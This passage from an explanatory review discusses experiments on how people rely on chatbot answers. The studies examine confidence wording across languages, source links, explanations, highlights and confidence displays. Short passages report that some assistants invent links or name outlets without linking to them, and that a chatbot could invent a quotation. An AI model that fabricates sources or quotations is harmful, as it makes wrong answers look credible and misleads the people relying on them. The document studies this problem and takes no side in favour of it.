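The same phrase can also have a different effect in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 a set of 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to express their confidence in words. When GPT-4o used a strongly confident phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak ones like "I think", which fits research showing that Japanese speakers hedge more.

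Bilingual people then played the trivia game in English and one other language. They relied on strongly confident phrases 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which makes sense if people are used to hearing "I think" from speakers who are fairly sure.

To estimate the risk of people relying on confident but wrong answers, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on a confident phrase by how often answers worded that way were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The comparison is rough, because it combines reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions. It also covers only confidently worded answers, and most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese were hedged. But the results show that a developer can't test a chatbot's hedges on English speakers and assume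 they will work for everyone.

Software might adjust the wording automatically. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how likely an answer is to be right, then have a language model rewrite it with a suitable hedge. They report that this improves calibration by up to 58%. However, they used language models rather than people to rate how confident each hedge in their collection sounds, and they note that different readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities.

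### Sources, explanations and highlights

A source link lets people check an answer. In a later experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants didn't learn which answers were right until the end.

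The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. They show how many of 100 questions people would get right if Theta's accuracy changed but people kept accepting its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if Theta is 50% accurate | Score if Theta is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
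| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 45 | 63 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48 | 72 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53 | 69 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52 | 74 |

When shown only the answers, people accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people accept more of both. Adding links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

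Links alone gave the best score when Theta was right half the time, but adding an explanation gives a better score once accuracy exceeds about 57%. Explanations make people accept more answers, which helps if most of those answers are right. Chatbots are now far more than 57% accurate on many subjects, so a display that increases overreliance could still improve the average decision. Such a display would be a bad choice for the bank if an occasional wrong answer can cost a customer €40,000.

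Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

People also treated links as a sign of quality. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some had good reason for this, because they had checked the AI's answer and rejected it. But participants also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had decided against Theta's answer when it gave no links.

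These links were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. The broadcasters' audit found that some assistants invented links or named an outlet without linking to it. Either could make a wrong answer more believable without helping anyone check it. Kim and colleagues also warn that bad links could do harm.

Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. In one such explanation, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plan the contradictions, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one, so the difference might be partly due to those three questions. A better chatbot would probably contradict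 itself less often, giving people fewer clues when it is wrong.

Highlighting can draw attention to a doubtful detail without casting doubt on the rest of the answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes two experiments in which people made consumer decisions with an AI search tool. In the first, when the AI's information was reliable, they decided about as accurately as people using ordinary search, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In the second, colour-coded highlights marked information that might be incorrect. People who saw the highlights spotted substantially more errors and made more accurate decisions overall, while most other measures stayed the same.

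Highlighting worked less well in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where people also followed less of the good advice. The tasks may explain the difference. Highlighting a doubtful product detail shows readers which fact to check, but a highlighted word in a logical argument doesn't show them what is wrong with the argument.

### Six displays and a revealed answer

The largest experiment on these displays also measured how trust changed when people learned whether the AI was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. In June 2025, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong.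 The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of the correct 100 mg.

Below or within the answer, participants saw one of six displays:

- no confidence or source information;
- a label for high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a confidence figure of 85% or 30%;
- icons showing the sources;
- source icons with confident or cautious wording, such as a statement that plant experts agree or advice to double-check.

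Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, then rated their trust again.

The displays had little effect even before participants knew whether the answers were right. Among those who saw a confidence display, high-confidence answers got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Participants therefore found it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a sign of low confidence made them only slightly more doubtful.

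Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did (d = 0.13 and 0.16). Higher trust alone is not a reason to prefer them, because the aim is for people to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

Learning whether the answer was right affected trust much more than the confidence display did. Among people who had seen a display, trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Once they knew, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to trust. Across all participants, there was a very large difference in trust between those who learned that the answer was right and those who learned that it was wrong (d = 1.94).

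Warren and colleagues say the uneven reaction resembles algorithm aversion, but it may be reasonable. The fall was 3.1 times the rise, close to the ratio of 3 that the Beta calculation gives for someone who expects a chatbot to be right 75% of the time.

The drop in trust was somewhat larger when the chatbot had shown high confidence (0.57 points) than when it had shown low confidence (0.41 points), averaged over right and wrong answers. People may resent a confident mistake more, as one interviewee in the same study suggested: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." But high confidence had also raised people's first ratings, which left more room for a drop, so they didn't necessarily end up with less trust.

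The researchers assigned confidence independently of correctness. A dangerous dose was as likely to come with high confidence as with low confidence, so the display could not have helped anyone spot the mistake. The experiment shows how people react to a display, but not whether an accurate one would improve their decisions. Participants made no decisions, and they couldn't open the sources because they saw only a screenshot. They also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy.

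### What people think confidence means

The same study included hour-long interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what a figure like 85% would mean. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

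Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but their differences show how an accurate confidence display could mislead. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows 85% confidence that the deposit guarantee is €150,000. A customer who takes this to mean a 15% risk of error might look up the limit before moving her savings, while one who thinks the bank has checked the amount would not.

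In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users about how they check answers. About 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Only 39 people said they never checked answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the AI's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. The least common were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

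Respondents most often checked information to make sure it was accurate for their own use (59%) or before sharing it (52%), and 39% checked because the subject was important. Knowing when an AI was unsure was rated as important by 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial decisions.

People may check less than they say. Nearly everyone in the survey reported checking sometimes, but 61% of participants in the experiment with Theta never opened a link. They had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own savings. People who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual. Before that experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

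### Which displays helped

The table groups the displays by how they affected people's judgements or decisions. "Better sorting" means people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Display | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links to real, mostly accurate sources | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Better sorting, even though most people never clicked |
| Highlights on doubtful facts | *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* | More errors spotted and better decisions |
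| First-person hedges | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Less agreement and more accurate answers, probably through better rejection of wrong answers |
| Hedges that match the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Better sorting in a simulation, but no better decisions |
| Calibrated score | Zhang and colleagues | Trust followed the score, but decisions did not clearly improve |
| Highlights on improbable words | Bo and colleagues | Mainly lower acceptance, with no clear gain in accuracy |
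| Explanations | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Higher acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Longer explanations | Steyvers and colleagues | Higher confidence without better sorting |
| High confidence unrelated to accuracy | Warren and colleagues | Slightly higher ratings for right and wrong answers alike |

The two displays at the top gave people something specific to check. A score or a hedge can show that an answer is doubtful, but people still need to find a better one.

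Links help only if people open them, so a designer could put the evidence next to the answer. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues liked the idea of seeing the relevant source passage, because they could compare it with the answer without searching a whole page. If the bank's chatbot had been required to display the sentence from the Evening Gazette that supported its figure, the customer would have seen either €100,000 or nothing. The passage would have to come directly from the newspaper's article, because the chatbot could invent a quotation as well as a figure.
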